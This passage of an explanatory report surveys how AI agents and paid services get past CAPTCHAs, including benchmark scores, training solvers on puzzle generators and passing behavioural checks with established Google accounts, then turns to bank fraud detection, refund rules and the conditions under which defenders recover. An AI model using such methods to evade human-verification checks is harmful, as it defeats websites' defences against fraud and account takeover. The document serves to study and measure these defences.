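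General-purpose AI agents took longer, because they also had to operate the web page. *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, by Roundtable, which sells bot detection, gives 2025 success rates of 60% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 often took so long to reason that the puzzle expired. By September 2026, off-the-shelf models were passing Google's live image challenges in 92.6% of sessions, according to *Robot Visions* (2026).

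A program can get past a CAPTCHA without a high success rate if the website lets it try again. If it solves each puzzle with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The weakest model in *Robot Visions* solved 43.5% of single challenges, which would give it a 94% chance of solving at least one in five attempts. A website can limit attempts, but people also fail sometimes and need another try.

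### Interactive puzzles

Designers then turned to interactive puzzles, such as sliding a piece into place, rotating an object or adding up dice. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 225 such puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3% of them and the best agent 40.0%.

That margin shrank within a year. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in February that leading models solved one of the 20 types every time, and a harder one 80% to 90% of the time. They proposed replacing them with 27 new types based on tasks that people do easily and agents do badly, such as following a moving object, judging which layer of a picture is furthest back, or dragging a piece to an exact spot. For 25 of the types, software generates each puzzle together with its answer, so a website would never run out of new ones.

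Liu and colleagues kept a puzzle type only if one AI model solved less than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. In the final test, people solved 98.8% of the puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average, while the best agent solved 5.9%. Choosing types that a model had already done badly on was bound to lower the scores of similar models, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

They also argue that attacks would be prohibitively expensive, since the best agent cost $3,122 to run. But the second-best agent solved 3.2% of the puzzles for $6.50 in total, or at most about $1.50 per solved puzzle. That is far too much for a spammer but not for somebody breaking into bank accounts.

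Another way to make puzzles harder for programs is to check how the visitor solves them. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of puzzle. When only the answers counted, the best model scored 90.0%. In a second round, the test page also recorded clicks and drags, and rejected a correct answer if those actions didn't fit a genuine solution. The same model's score fell to 23.8%, and the best score in that round was another model's 45.0%.

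Programs have since improved on all of these puzzles:

| Puzzles | Best early score by a program | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Google's image grids | about 70% (2016) | 100% (2024) |
| Open CaptchaWorld's 20 types | 40.0% (2025) | 71.7% (September 2026) |
| Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | 5.9% (February 2026) | 47.6% (September 2026) |
| HLL, with behaviour checked | 45.0% (June 2026) | 80.0% (October 2026) |

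The 71.7% comes from *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which introduced new puzzles of the same 20 types. People scored 94.1% on those puzzles. The 47.6% comes from *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) and appears to cover only 15 of the 27 types. The 80.0% comes from *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) and covers nine kinds of puzzle, compared with eight in the earlier test.

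The comparisons are therefore rough, and the details of a test can affect the score as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.0% in *HLL* but solved only 23.3% of the Open CaptchaWorld puzzles in the UI-Venus-2 tests. Schneier (2026) noted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* that even in September 2026 one of Anthropic's most powerful models could get stuck on a simple picture puzzle. But all four sets of scores moved in the same direction, and the later ones did so within months.

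CAPTCHAs provide nearly ideal conditions for training an AI model to solve them, because a website has to generate them cheaply in huge numbers and have a computer grade them. The model can practise on endless fresh puzzles and learn from the grades. Zhang and colleagues started with a small open model that solved only 11.4% of the puzzles, mainly because it rarely pressed the submit button. Training on examples of correct solutions raised its score to 70.5%, and practice with rewards from the puzzles' own checker raised it further. The trained model outscored the three commercial models in the test, which scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. An attacker could use the generator behind the Next-Gen puzzles to train a solver in the same way.

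Defenders can still gain some time by changing the puzzle. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) redesigned one picture puzzle to require counting and precise clicks, and the success rate of leading models fell from over 95% to 0%. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) used keyboard symbols to draw strings of letters and digits, and no model read any of the 500 strings correctly, though Chong doubts that this will last.

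A simulated contest suggests that such gains may be short-lived. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a study in which a solver combined a fast program that recognised familiar pictures with a slower general-purpose AI model. The defender could alter the pictures so that the fast program got every one wrong. But the alterations did not affect the slower model, so the solver used that model's answers to retrain the fast program. The defender made new alterations every month for a simulated year, and the solver recovered each time.

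The bargain of 2003 has only partly worked out. *CaptchaArena* shows that CAPTCHAs are now useful practice for AI agents that operate computers. But most of the progress came from work on other problems. Engineers built better models to recognise objects, read documents and complete tasks online, and those models could then solve CAPTCHAs too.

### Paying people to solve them

Attackers never had to wait for AI to get past CAPTCHAs, because a program can copy a puzzle, send it to a paid worker and type in the worker's answer. The price of this service fell from nearly $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1 in 2009. At the 2009 price and 90% accuracy, a million correct solutions take about 1.11 million attempts and cost about $1,100. Even a puzzle that no program can solve gives no protection against this method, because people must be able to solve it. Paid workers would presumably solve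 the Next-Gen puzzles about as well as the people in the test did.

A CAPTCHA that anyone can pay to get past still makes attacks more expensive. Suppose a criminal has a list of stolen passwords, and one in 1,000 of them works on a certain website. If each attempt requires a solved CAPTCHA at 0.11 cents, each account the criminal takes over costs about $1.10. This would deter somebody who expects to earn 50 cents from each account, but not somebody who expects to steal $50.

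That price has hardly fallen since. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven solving services that charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand, and five of them charge at least $1. Prices have held up even though many such services now use AI alongside human workers, perhaps because newer puzzles take more work or because customers don't mind paying a tenth of a cent per solution. Attackers with suitable hardware can pay less. A demonstration solver built by United Nations University can use a free AI model on a laptop, and each solution then costs only the electricity.

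### Judging the visitor

Because a correct answer had become weak evidence that a visitor was human, defenders began to look at the visitor as well. In 2014 Google introduced a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot" and showed the image grid only to visitors whose behaviour looked suspicious. The next version, reCAPTCHA v3, has no puzzle. It scores each visit from 0 to 1 using signals such as mouse movements, cookies and the history of the visitor's internet address, and by default a website accepts scores of 0.5 or more. Spam filters changed in a similar way when they began to rely more on the sender's record than on the message's wording.

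Behavioural scoring is now the usual type of CAPTCHA. Ousat and colleagues searched about 350,000 popular websites for four leading CAPTCHA services and found at least one on 35,786 of them. Two-thirds of those used reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors' behaviour. The search covered only front pages, so it missed many CAPTCHAs on login and sign-up pages.

The change has hurt the solving services. In tests on the researchers' own websites, paid services got past the puzzles 100% of the time but past reCAPTCHA v3 an average of 23% of the time. Even Plesner's team, whose program solved every image grid, had to keep switching internet addresses, because Google blocked addresses that solved too many puzzles or gave them harder ones.

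Ousat and colleagues tested eight AI agents and found that whether they passed Google's checks depended strongly on the browser. Agents that had failed began to pass once they ran in an ordinary copy of Chrome, signed in to a Google account with an established history. The same account worked for different agents and added no measurable cost per attempt. In these tests, the score depended more on the account than on who was using it. Google can close accounts for misuse, so large-scale attackers would need a supply of them.

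*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), by Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues at the French research institute Inria and several universities, examines whether websites can spot AI agents. Between January and May 2026, the researchers sent six agents to a set of test websites with different defences. Some agents got past every defence. But when the researchers combined details of each visitor's network connection, browser and page requests, they could tell all six agents from people and from one another. Software meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot.

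The commercial defences missed some agents entirely, while a better method caught all six. That is encouraging for defenders, but a major limitation is that the researchers' examples of human visitors came from their own machines. The public uses a much more varied mix of old phones, unusual browsers and company networks. A method with a 1% false positive rate would turn away 10,000 of a website's million human visitors.

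Roundtable sells bot detection, and its *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* reports that five systems caught between 33% and 87% of bots, with Roundtable's own product ranked first. The test didn't measure false positives, and nobody had adapted the bots to beat a particular system.

Some vendors say that puzzles still work. United Nations University reports that hCaptcha, a rival of Google's service, claimed in February 2026 that its puzzles "evolve in lockstep" with AI. But hCaptcha sells these puzzles, and it was among the services that paid solvers beat in tests by Ousat and colleagues. Those solvers may have used people, so their success doesn't prove that AI alone can keep up. Roundtable suggests that puzzles may also seem to work because many commercial AI agents refuse to attempt them. That wouldn't stop an attacker, who can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

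### Hardware that vouches for its owner

Device attestation checks a visitor's device instead of setting a task that people do better than programs. The phone or computer contains a secret key that its owner can't easily copy, and a cleverer AI model doesn't make the key easier to forge. The manufacturer's system uses the key to confirm to a website that the request comes from a genuine, unmodified device, without revealing who the owner is. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of all websites, already lets many users of Apple's Safari browser skip CAPTCHAs this way.

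But the key proves only that the device is real, not that a person is using it. An AI agent running on a real phone passes, as does a rack of phones in a warehouse. Whether this deters attackers depends on how many checks each device may pass. Suppose an attacker buys old phones for $50 each, and each one can pass 100 checks a day for a year. Every thousand passes then cost $1.37, about as much as hiring people to solve puzzles. With a limit of 10 checks a day, they would cost $13.70. Defenders can raise this price whenever they like, unlike the price of solving a puzzle, though a low limit would also block people who browse a lot.

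Google has also gone back to testing the visitor's body. In June 2026 it began asking some users to make hand gestures in front of a camera while software tracked 21 points on the hand. Kaspersky's *AI beat CAPTCHA. What's next?* reports that security researchers say they have already fooled the check with a photograph of a hand. Google can probably fix that flaw. But like earlier CAPTCHAs, the check depends on something programs can't yet do well. Programs would have to produce a convincing video of a moving hand, and AI video has been improving quickly.

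### One-way drift in a contest that continues

The original test is a clear example of one-way drift toward the attackers. Programs went from failing at distorted text to beating people on some of it, then did the same with image grids, and are now getting close to solving interactive puzzles. Each redesign restored the defenders' lead for a while, but no type of puzzle seems to have become secure again after programs learned to solve it. People can't get much better at these tests, so defenders can't widen the gap from their side. A website that relies on a puzzle alone has probably passed the point of no return, because paid workers can solve whatever programs can't.

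In the wider contest over keeping bots out, though, the advantage has swung back and forth. Paid solvers could beat the puzzles every time until defenders moved to scoring, which cut the solvers' success to 23%. Agents with established accounts then got past the scoring, and the Inria results suggest that defenders could catch many of those agents by combining more signals. The swings continue because defenders stopped relying on a difference in ability and began relying on things such as accounts, internet addresses and devices, which attackers have to buy or build up however intelligent their software is.

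Telling people from programs, which CAPTCHAs were meant to do, is also becoming less useful. Many people now send an AI agent to book a table or compare prices, so a shop that blocks every program will turn away customers. The shop needs to know whether a visitor will misuse the site, and a program that follows the site's rules may be a better visitor than a paid human fraudster. Defenders who screen for misuse can stop trying to tell people from programs without losing the contest. A website that needs real people, such as one that runs an opinion poll, doesn't have that option, and its position has become much worse.

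### What the change has cost

Some of the harms will be hard to undo. To score visitors, reCAPTCHA collects details of their browser, device, mouse movements and login state. France's data protection authority ruled that it used too much personal data for purposes other than security, according to United Nations University. Other services collect less, but any system that judges visitors by their past has to keep some record of it. In 2003, the designers wanted a test that worked even if everyone knew how it was built, whereas behavioural scoring works better if outsiders don't know which signals count. That secrecy also makes it difficult for people who are wrongly rejected to find out why.

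Puzzles have always shut some people out. Blind users can't see an image grid, and in a 2010 study up to half of the people who tried an audio version gave up. For these users, background checks are an improvement when they work. But a visitor who gets a low score may still have to solve a puzzle, and the remaining puzzles need steady hands and good eyesight. A hand-gesture test would add a barrier for people who can't move their fingers freely.

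People have also learned from CAPTCHAs to follow odd instructions from a web page without asking why. Criminals now show fake CAPTCHAs that trick visitors into installing malware, and one security firm attributed 58% of the incidents it could identify in 2025 to this method.

Device vouchers also depend on a few companies. Anyone could write a distorted-text CAPTCHA, but only the maker of a device can build in a key that websites will trust, and for phones that mostly means Apple or Google. People who use Linux, older devices or machines they built themselves often can't get a voucher and have to pass slower checks. As with email, where size helped the largest providers, a small website can't easily refuse to take part. If it stops accepting vouchers, it has to go back to puzzles that programs can solve or make every visitor register.

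## Payment fraud and fraud detection

Criminals who get past a CAPTCHA with stolen passwords usually want money, and banks have another chance to stop them when the money moves. In payment fraud, a criminal either makes a payment without the account holder's permission or tricks the account holder into making it. Banks record losses from both kinds of fraud, so the advantage is easier to measure than in the other contests. The law can also decide who bears the loss, because a bank can refund stolen money in full, unlike time lost to spam.

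### How a bank scores a payment

When a customer makes a payment, the bank's software looks at details such as the amount, the time, the device and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. A model trained on past payments uses these details to estimate the probability *p* that the payment is fraudulent. If *p* is above a threshold, the bank stops the payment or asks for more proof.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the bank loses *L* if it lets a fraud through, and *C* if it stops a legitimate payment, because staff have to deal with an annoyed customer. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of *pL*, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The bank should therefore stop the payment when:

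*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

If a false alarm costs £5, a bank that has to refund the whole loss on a £2,000 payment should stop the payment when the chance of fraud is above 5/2,005, or about 0.25%. If it has to refund only half, the threshold doubles to about 0.5%. If it refunds nothing, *L* is zero, the threshold is 100%, and the bank has no direct financial reason to stop any payment. A law about refunds can therefore change how many payments a bank stops even if its software stays the same.

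Even a good fraud detector raises mostly false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It classifies 99% of payments correctly, but it raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

Real card fraud is even rarer. EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Union's banking regulator and central bank, puts it at 0.015% of card payments by number in 2024, or 150 in a million. In a million payments, the same detector would raise 135 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Half of its alarms would be real only if it flagged about one in 7,400 legitimate payments. This is why banks often start with a simple check, such as a message to the customer's phone, before they block anything.

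### What a bank does not find out

A spam filter can learn from users within minutes, but a bank may wait months to hear that a payment was fraudulent. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, found that in British scams from April to December 2023, victims reported 80% of the eventual total by value within six months. Victims of fake investments may take 18 months on average to report the fraud, and in a survey only half of scam victims sought a refund. Until somebody reports a fraud, the bank's records show a normal payment, and a model trained on those records learns to classify similar payments as safe.

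If a bank blocks a payment and the customer gives up, nobody may ever learn whether it was fraud. If the bank records it as fraud and trains its detection model on that record, it reinforces any mistake the model made. A bank could let a small random sample of suspicious payments through to see which are fraudulent, but it would be knowingly paying some criminals.

This also makes official figures on prevented fraud uncertain. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade association of British banks, reports that banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 criminals tried to steal. The same calculation gives 67p for 2020, 62p for 2022 and 67p for 2024. Between 2022 and 2025, attempted fraud rose by about a quarter while losses fell slightly, from £727 million to £703 million. Banks therefore seem to have become better at stopping fraud,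 though some of the payments they stopped may have been legitimate.

### Chip cards

A card's magnetic stripe gives the same data every time, so a criminal can copy it with a device hidden in a cash machine and make a counterfeit card. A chip contains a secret key and uses it to compute a new code for each payment, so copying one code doesn't help a criminal make the next payment.

British banks widely introduced chip-and-PIN cards between 2004 and 2006. Losses from counterfeit cards still rose to about £170 million in 2008, because criminals could use copied magnetic stripes in countries without chip readers. As more countries adopted chips, these losses fell to £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in 2025. For this method of attack, the advantage has moved towards the defenders without swinging back.

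Chips did not protect purchases made online or by phone, where the buyer only types or reads out the card's details. British losses from fraud on these purchases rose from about £150 million in 2004 to nearly £330 million in 2008. Part of this increase came from criminals switching away from the kinds of fraud that chips had made harder, and part came from the growth of online shopping, which gave criminals more to steal.

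The United States switched to chip cards about ten years later. From October 2015, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard made shops pay for counterfeit fraud if the customer's card had a chip that the shop couldn't read. The Federal Reserve estimates that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose by more, from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

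UK Finance's figures show what happened next in Britain. The two columns on scams add up its eight categories of scams in which victims send the money themselves, for which comparable data begin in 2020:

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote card purchases | Scams that redirect a payment | Scams with a false offer or relationship | All card fraud per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m | – | – | 8.4p |
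| 2020 | £8.7m | £452.6m | £220.3m | £200.5m | 7.6p |
| 2021 | £4.7m | £412.5m | £284.2m | £298.8m | 6.3p |
| 2022 | £4.7m | £395.7m | £240.5m | £244.6m | 6.0p |
| 2023 | £4.7m | £360.5m | £198.1m | £261.5m | 5.8p |
| 2024 | £3.9m | £412.5m | £160.1m | £323.9m | 6.0p |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | £139.3m | £437.2m | 5.7p |

Total card fraud losses fell by only 4% between 2016 and 2025, from £618 million to £595 million. But people spent much more on cards, so fraud per £100 of spending fell by about a third. Defenders did well by that measure but badly by the number of cases, which more than doubled from 1.8 million to 3.8 million. Criminals now steal from many more people but take less from each, and the average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. Banks refund victims in almost all of these cases, so most victims lose time rather than money.

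### Strong customer authentication

European lawmakers responded to remote fraud by requiring strong customer authentication. The payer must give two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the resulting code works only for that amount and that recipient, so a criminal who intercepts it can't use it for another payment.

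The requirement took effect in 2020 and seems to have worked well for cards. In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) made without strong authentication had about twice the fraud rate of those made with it, according to the EBA and ECB. The rate was about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law doesn't require these checks and sellers often don't use them (EBA, 2025).

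Neither comparison isolates the effect of the extra proof, because sellers outside the area differ in other ways and banks choose which payments to exempt. A payment company with a low fraud rate may skip the extra proof for online payments of up to €500 that its software scores as low-risk. Since the exempted card payments include many that looked safe, the true benefit is probably larger than a factor of two.

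Comparing fraud rates for payments with and without strong authentication can be misleading. Bank transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it, but many of the transfers exempted from it were between a customer's own accounts or went through secure company systems, which criminals rarely attack.

Some attackers adapted by moving to payments across borders, much as criminals had once taken copied magnetic stripes abroad. About 30% of European card fraud by value in 2024 involved payments to recipients outside the area. Other attackers persuade victims to read out the one-time passcode their bank has just sent, then use it to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on their own phones. UK Finance thinks passcodes have still reduced the average loss per case.

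The largest change was that more criminals tricked victims into making the payment themselves. Identity checks don't stop this, because the real customer is making the payment. In the European figures, such manipulation made up 65% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024.

Total payment fraud in the area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, or €2 in every €100,000. The risk and the share of losses that customers bear differ greatly by type of payment:

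| Type of payment, 2024 | Value of fraud | Fraud per €100,000 paid | Share of losses borne by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers | €2.5bn | about €1 | 85% |
| Cards | €1.3bn | €33 | 38% |
| Cash withdrawals | about €135m | €10 | 53% |
| Direct debits | €112m | about €1 | 53% |
| E-money | about €102m | €18 | 26% |

Bank transfers may well be the most dangerous way for an ordinary customer to pay. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155, against €76 for a fraudulent card payment, and customers rarely got the money back. Transfers look like the safest way to pay partly because the total value of transfers includes very large payments between companies.

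### Scams in which victims send the money

Defenders had some success against scams in which a criminal poses as the victim's bank, boss or solicitor and supplies a new account number to redirect a payment. British banks now check whether the name the payer typed matches the name on the receiving account, and they show warnings before the money leaves. Losses from these scams halved between 2021 and 2025.

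Over the same four years, losses rose by nearly half in scams where victims pay the person they meant to pay, but for goods, an investment or a relationship that turns out to be fake. Name checks don't stop these scams because the name is correct. Victims who trust the recipient tend to ignore warnings, and criminals often start with small payments that look normal. Romance scams involved 9.7 payments on average in 2025.

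Other countries report similar increases. Belgian banks recorded €369 million of payment fraud in 2025, 35% more than the year before, including €307 million by bank transfer, according to The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026). In Ireland, losses rose by more than a quarter to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

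### Making banks pay

Until October 2024, a British bank that received stolen money usually owed the victim nothing. Some banks refunded their own customers under a voluntary code, but the bank holding the criminal's account had little financial reason to look for such accounts, known as mule accounts. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving firm owes half. For the receiving firm, *L* in the threshold formula rose from close to zero to half of the payment.

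Firms that had been receiving the most stolen money improved the most. Frontier Economics found that the five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94% within a year. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no progress. One firm outside the voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then bought new machine-learning models, began holding risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. A firm that had followed the code said it would not otherwise have made major changes to its checks on mule accounts at that time.

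The evaluation had no control group, because the rules applied to every firm at once. Firms with unusually high fraud rates would probably have improved somewhat anyway, as extreme results tend to move back towards the average, but that can't explain the fall across the whole market. Scam losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million transferred, and total losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Together with the interviews, this is fairly good evidence that moving the liability led firms to invest in defence. The Payment Systems Regulator, which commissioned the study, goes further and attributes the whole fall to the policy in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*.

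UK Finance reports that scam losses rose by 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict this. But it counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Investment scams account for £114 million of the £117 million rise in UK Finance's total for these scams between 2023 and 2025. Victims are slow to discover false investments, so many of these payments probably date from before the new rules. That delay also means Frontier Economics could not yet measure investment scams under the rules, so the real improvement may be smaller than £73 million.

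Firms refunded £72.6 million under the scheme in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). The average over the past four quarters was £62.4 million. This could mean fraud is rising again or that victims of older scams are coming forward.

Some scammers also moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that personal losses from scams using international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. Even if this £39 million increase came entirely from scammers switching payment types, it would offset only about half of the £73 million fall. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023 and most were already counted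 in the main figures. The consumer group Which? also points to a sharp increase in scam transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the scheme doesn't cover either, though these losses were still small, at £9.2 million in 2025.

There is little sign so far that customers have become careless because they expect refunds, which is one objection to refunding them. This may be because only 24% of consumers in a survey knew about the rules. The scheme also cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in detection, staff and administration. Total refunds stayed about the same, because firms refunded a larger share of a smaller total loss.

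Banks want the law to make technology and telephone companies contribute as well. In the cases UK Finance analysed, 66% of these scams began online and 17% by phone or text message. A social network that sells a fraudulent advert earns money from it and usually pays none of the victims, so its *L* is close to zero. Banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but there is some evidence that platforms could do more. In one trial, a large platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts when it used information from the banks.

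### AI voices, faces and fraud detectors

AI can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording and put a false face on a video call. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what turned out to be AI-generated colleagues. If such methods had given attackers a large advantage, losses should have risen first in frauds that depend on impersonation. In Britain they fell:

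| Type of fraud | Highest annual loss, with year | Loss in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a company's chief executive | £13.4m (2022) | £5.6m |
| Posing as police or bank staff | £137.3m (2021) | £55.5m |
| Posing as another organisation | £77.5m (2021) | £36.9m |
| Taking money through telephone banking | £29.6m (2016) | £7.9m |
| Opening a card account in another person's name | £31.8m (2023) | £16.1m |

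The first three rows begin in 2020 and the others in 2016. The fall in telephone banking fraud is surprising, because many banks there identify customers by voice. UK Finance reports that voice recognition still works well, though fewer people now bank by phone.

These figures are better evidence than the number of attempts, which the security company BioCatch says rose by 62% at nine British financial institutions in 2025. But the figures don't show that AI has been harmless, because UK Finance has no category for AI and victims often can't tell whether a criminal used it. AI may have contributed to the record losses from investment and romance scams, since scammers can use it to write convincing messages to hundreds of people at once. The consumer group Which? blames AI for part of the increase but doesn't measure how much. Losses from the rarest frauds can also change suddenly. A single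 theft as large as Arup's would have more than quadrupled Britain's 2025 total for losses to scammers posing as chief executives.

There is just as little measured evidence of how much AI helps defenders. The firm that bought new machine-learning models after the 2024 rules reported losses about 50% below its forecast, even though its payments grew quickly. But it made the forecast itself and introduced warnings, payment holds and customer education at the same time. Banks used machine learning to detect card fraud long before the recent language models, so the rise in the share of fraud they stop can't be credited to new AI alone.

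### Money that does not come back

A refund repays the victim, but the criminal usually keeps the stolen money. In the first year of the British rules, the victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to refund. Criminals move the money through several mule accounts, often within minutes, and each transfer gives banks less chance to freeze it. UK Finance therefore argues that refunds alone don't stop fraud, because gangs still keep the money. Refunds reduce the gangs' income only if banks respond to the cost by blocking more payments.

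Many victims also get no refund. British victims who were tricked into sending money themselves lost £576 million in 2025 and got back £354 million. They recovered 78% of losses to purchase scams, 48% of losses to investment scams and only 20% of losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive. The mandatory refund scheme doesn't cover savings that a victim sends directly to an account abroad, and a British bank has little power to recover them. In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of losses from transfer fraud in 2024, so victims there usually lose the money permanently.

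Faster payments leave less time to prevent fraud. Between early 2022 and late 2024, the number of instant euro transfers roughly doubled while the number of fraudulent ones nearly tripled, although the value of fraud grew more slowly than the value of payments. Since October 2025, most banks in the euro area have had to offer instant transfers and check that the recipient's name matches the account before sending them. The check should help against redirected payments, but it won't catch a fake investment scheme that gives its correct account name, and anyone who sends their savings to one by instant transfer will lose them within seconds.

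## What decided whether the losing side recovered

A victim of payment fraud can lose money for good while banks and criminals carry on as before. The other four contests have also outlasted many of the people they harmed:

| Contest | Measure | Who led, and when | Time to respond | What turned the lead | Lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | Spam reaching inboxes | Spammers in 2002 and 2006; filters in 2003 and since about 2011 | Spammers: a week or more. Defenders: 3 to 18 months | Filters that learn, shared blocklists, seized servers | Open relays; easy delivery from a new private server |
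| Malware | Machines infected, data recovered | Worms in 2003; defenders against most worms after 2004; ransomware gangs gaining until 2023 | Hours for a signature, a year for Windows | Simulated computers, firewalls, clean copies | Data without backups; the secrecy of stolen files |
| Software flaws | Flaws used before owners patch | Attackers on unpatched machines throughout; defenders gaining at finding flaws in 2026 | Attackers: days. Defenders: days to many months | Fuzzing, AI search, automatic updates | The security of devices that no longer get patches |
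| CAPTCHAs | Share of puzzles that programs solve | Defenders after each redesign, then programs | Attackers: years at first, months by 2026 | Scoring accounts, addresses and devices | Puzzles as proof that a visitor is human |
| Payment fraud | Money lost per £100 paid | Criminals online after chip cards arrived; banks on cards since; scammers with fake investments by 2025 | Years for chips, about a year for refund rules | Chips, extra proof of identity, refunds owed by the receiving bank | Savings that nobody refunded |

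The advantage swung back and forth most clearly in spam and malware. It drifted only towards attackers with CAPTCHA puzzles and only towards defenders with counterfeit cards, although in both cases the wider contest kept swinging because the losing side switched to other methods. With software flaws, the lead can still change on a browser that updates itself, but it only moves towards the attacker on an unsupported router.

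None of the five contests as a whole reached a point of no return. Email might have reached one if nobody had paid for filters, and a website that relies only on a puzzle probably has reached one.

Attackers usually responded faster than defenders. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, expects spammers to get around any new detection method within weeks, which fits what Hotmail's engineers saw. Defenders were quick when one company could act alone, as McAfee did in 1989, and slow when thousands of organisations had to act together. Closing open relays took years, and sender authentication took nearly twenty. Defenders could still recover after these delays because they lost little while they waited.

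### Six conditions for recovery

A losing side recovers if its response shrinks the attacker's lead faster than the attacker can extend it. Someone has to know about the loss, have the tools and people to act, and have something sound to rebuild from. The defender also has to survive until the response takes effect. Recovery is easier if the attacker has a reason to hold back, and if the defender can change the terms of the contest when improving within them isn't enough.

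The losing side has to notice its losses before it can recover. Email users report spam within minutes, while victims of fake investments can take more than a year to report them, and British banks have found such scams among the hardest to reduce. But not every victim has to notice. The firewall that Microsoft turned on after the Blaster worm also protected people who didn't know worms existed.

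The losing side must also keep the means to respond. A rootkit can take these away by falsifying the data an antivirus program reads, and the owner of an unsupported router never had them. The means can belong to someone else, as long as the attacker can't reach them. After NotPetya destroyed most of its Windows machines, Maersk recovered with people and networks borrowed from other companies.

A trusted fallback matters most when an attack can corrupt the tools the defender would use to respond. Such a fallback saved Maersk several weeks, and many ransomware victims restore their data from backups. Spam filters recovered without one because a message that gets past a filter doesn't damage it.

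Losses should be small relative to what the defender needs to keep going. Payment fraud takes such a small share of all payments that banks can refund victims and stay in business. Spam once made up most email, but email survived because each spam message took its reader only a few seconds.

The losing side is also more likely to recover if the attacker needs the system to keep working. A reply to *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of foxes and rabbits. When rabbits become scarce, foxes starve or stop breeding, and the rabbits recover. But foxes can also eat mice, and an attacker with another source of income likewise has less reason to spare its victims. Even attackers who depend on the system may not hold back. Each spammer gains from sending more mail, while all spammers share the damage to email. Maersk recovered from NotPetya even though the malware's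 makers didn't need the systems they attacked to keep working. The reply also notes that species often die out in a sealed jar, where the prey has nowhere to hide, whereas Maersk could draw on resources outside its own network.

Finally, the defender may be able to change the rules. British regulators did so when they made receiving banks share the cost of refunds, and the firms with the worst records then improved the most. Websites also did so when they stopped relying on puzzles and began scoring visitors. But after American shops became liable for counterfeit cards, remote card fraud rose by more than in-person fraud fell, though online shopping was also growing.

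In every recovery, the losing side or an outside helper noticed the loss, and at least one of them still had the means to respond. Defenders sometimes recovered without the other four conditions. For example, spam filters regained the lead in 2003 without any change of rules. This ranking is tentative because the conditions come from the same cases used to test them. None of the five contests ended, so they can't show what happens to a whole contest when the first two conditions fail.

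### Does the balance ever change for long?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes a broader case for recovery in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. Since the 1970s the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold, yet no country has gained a decisive advantage in cyberattacks, and malware doesn't threaten a large part of the online economy. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, to nearly five times its original size, which Tabarrok considers roughly in line with the growth of the economy and of its online share.

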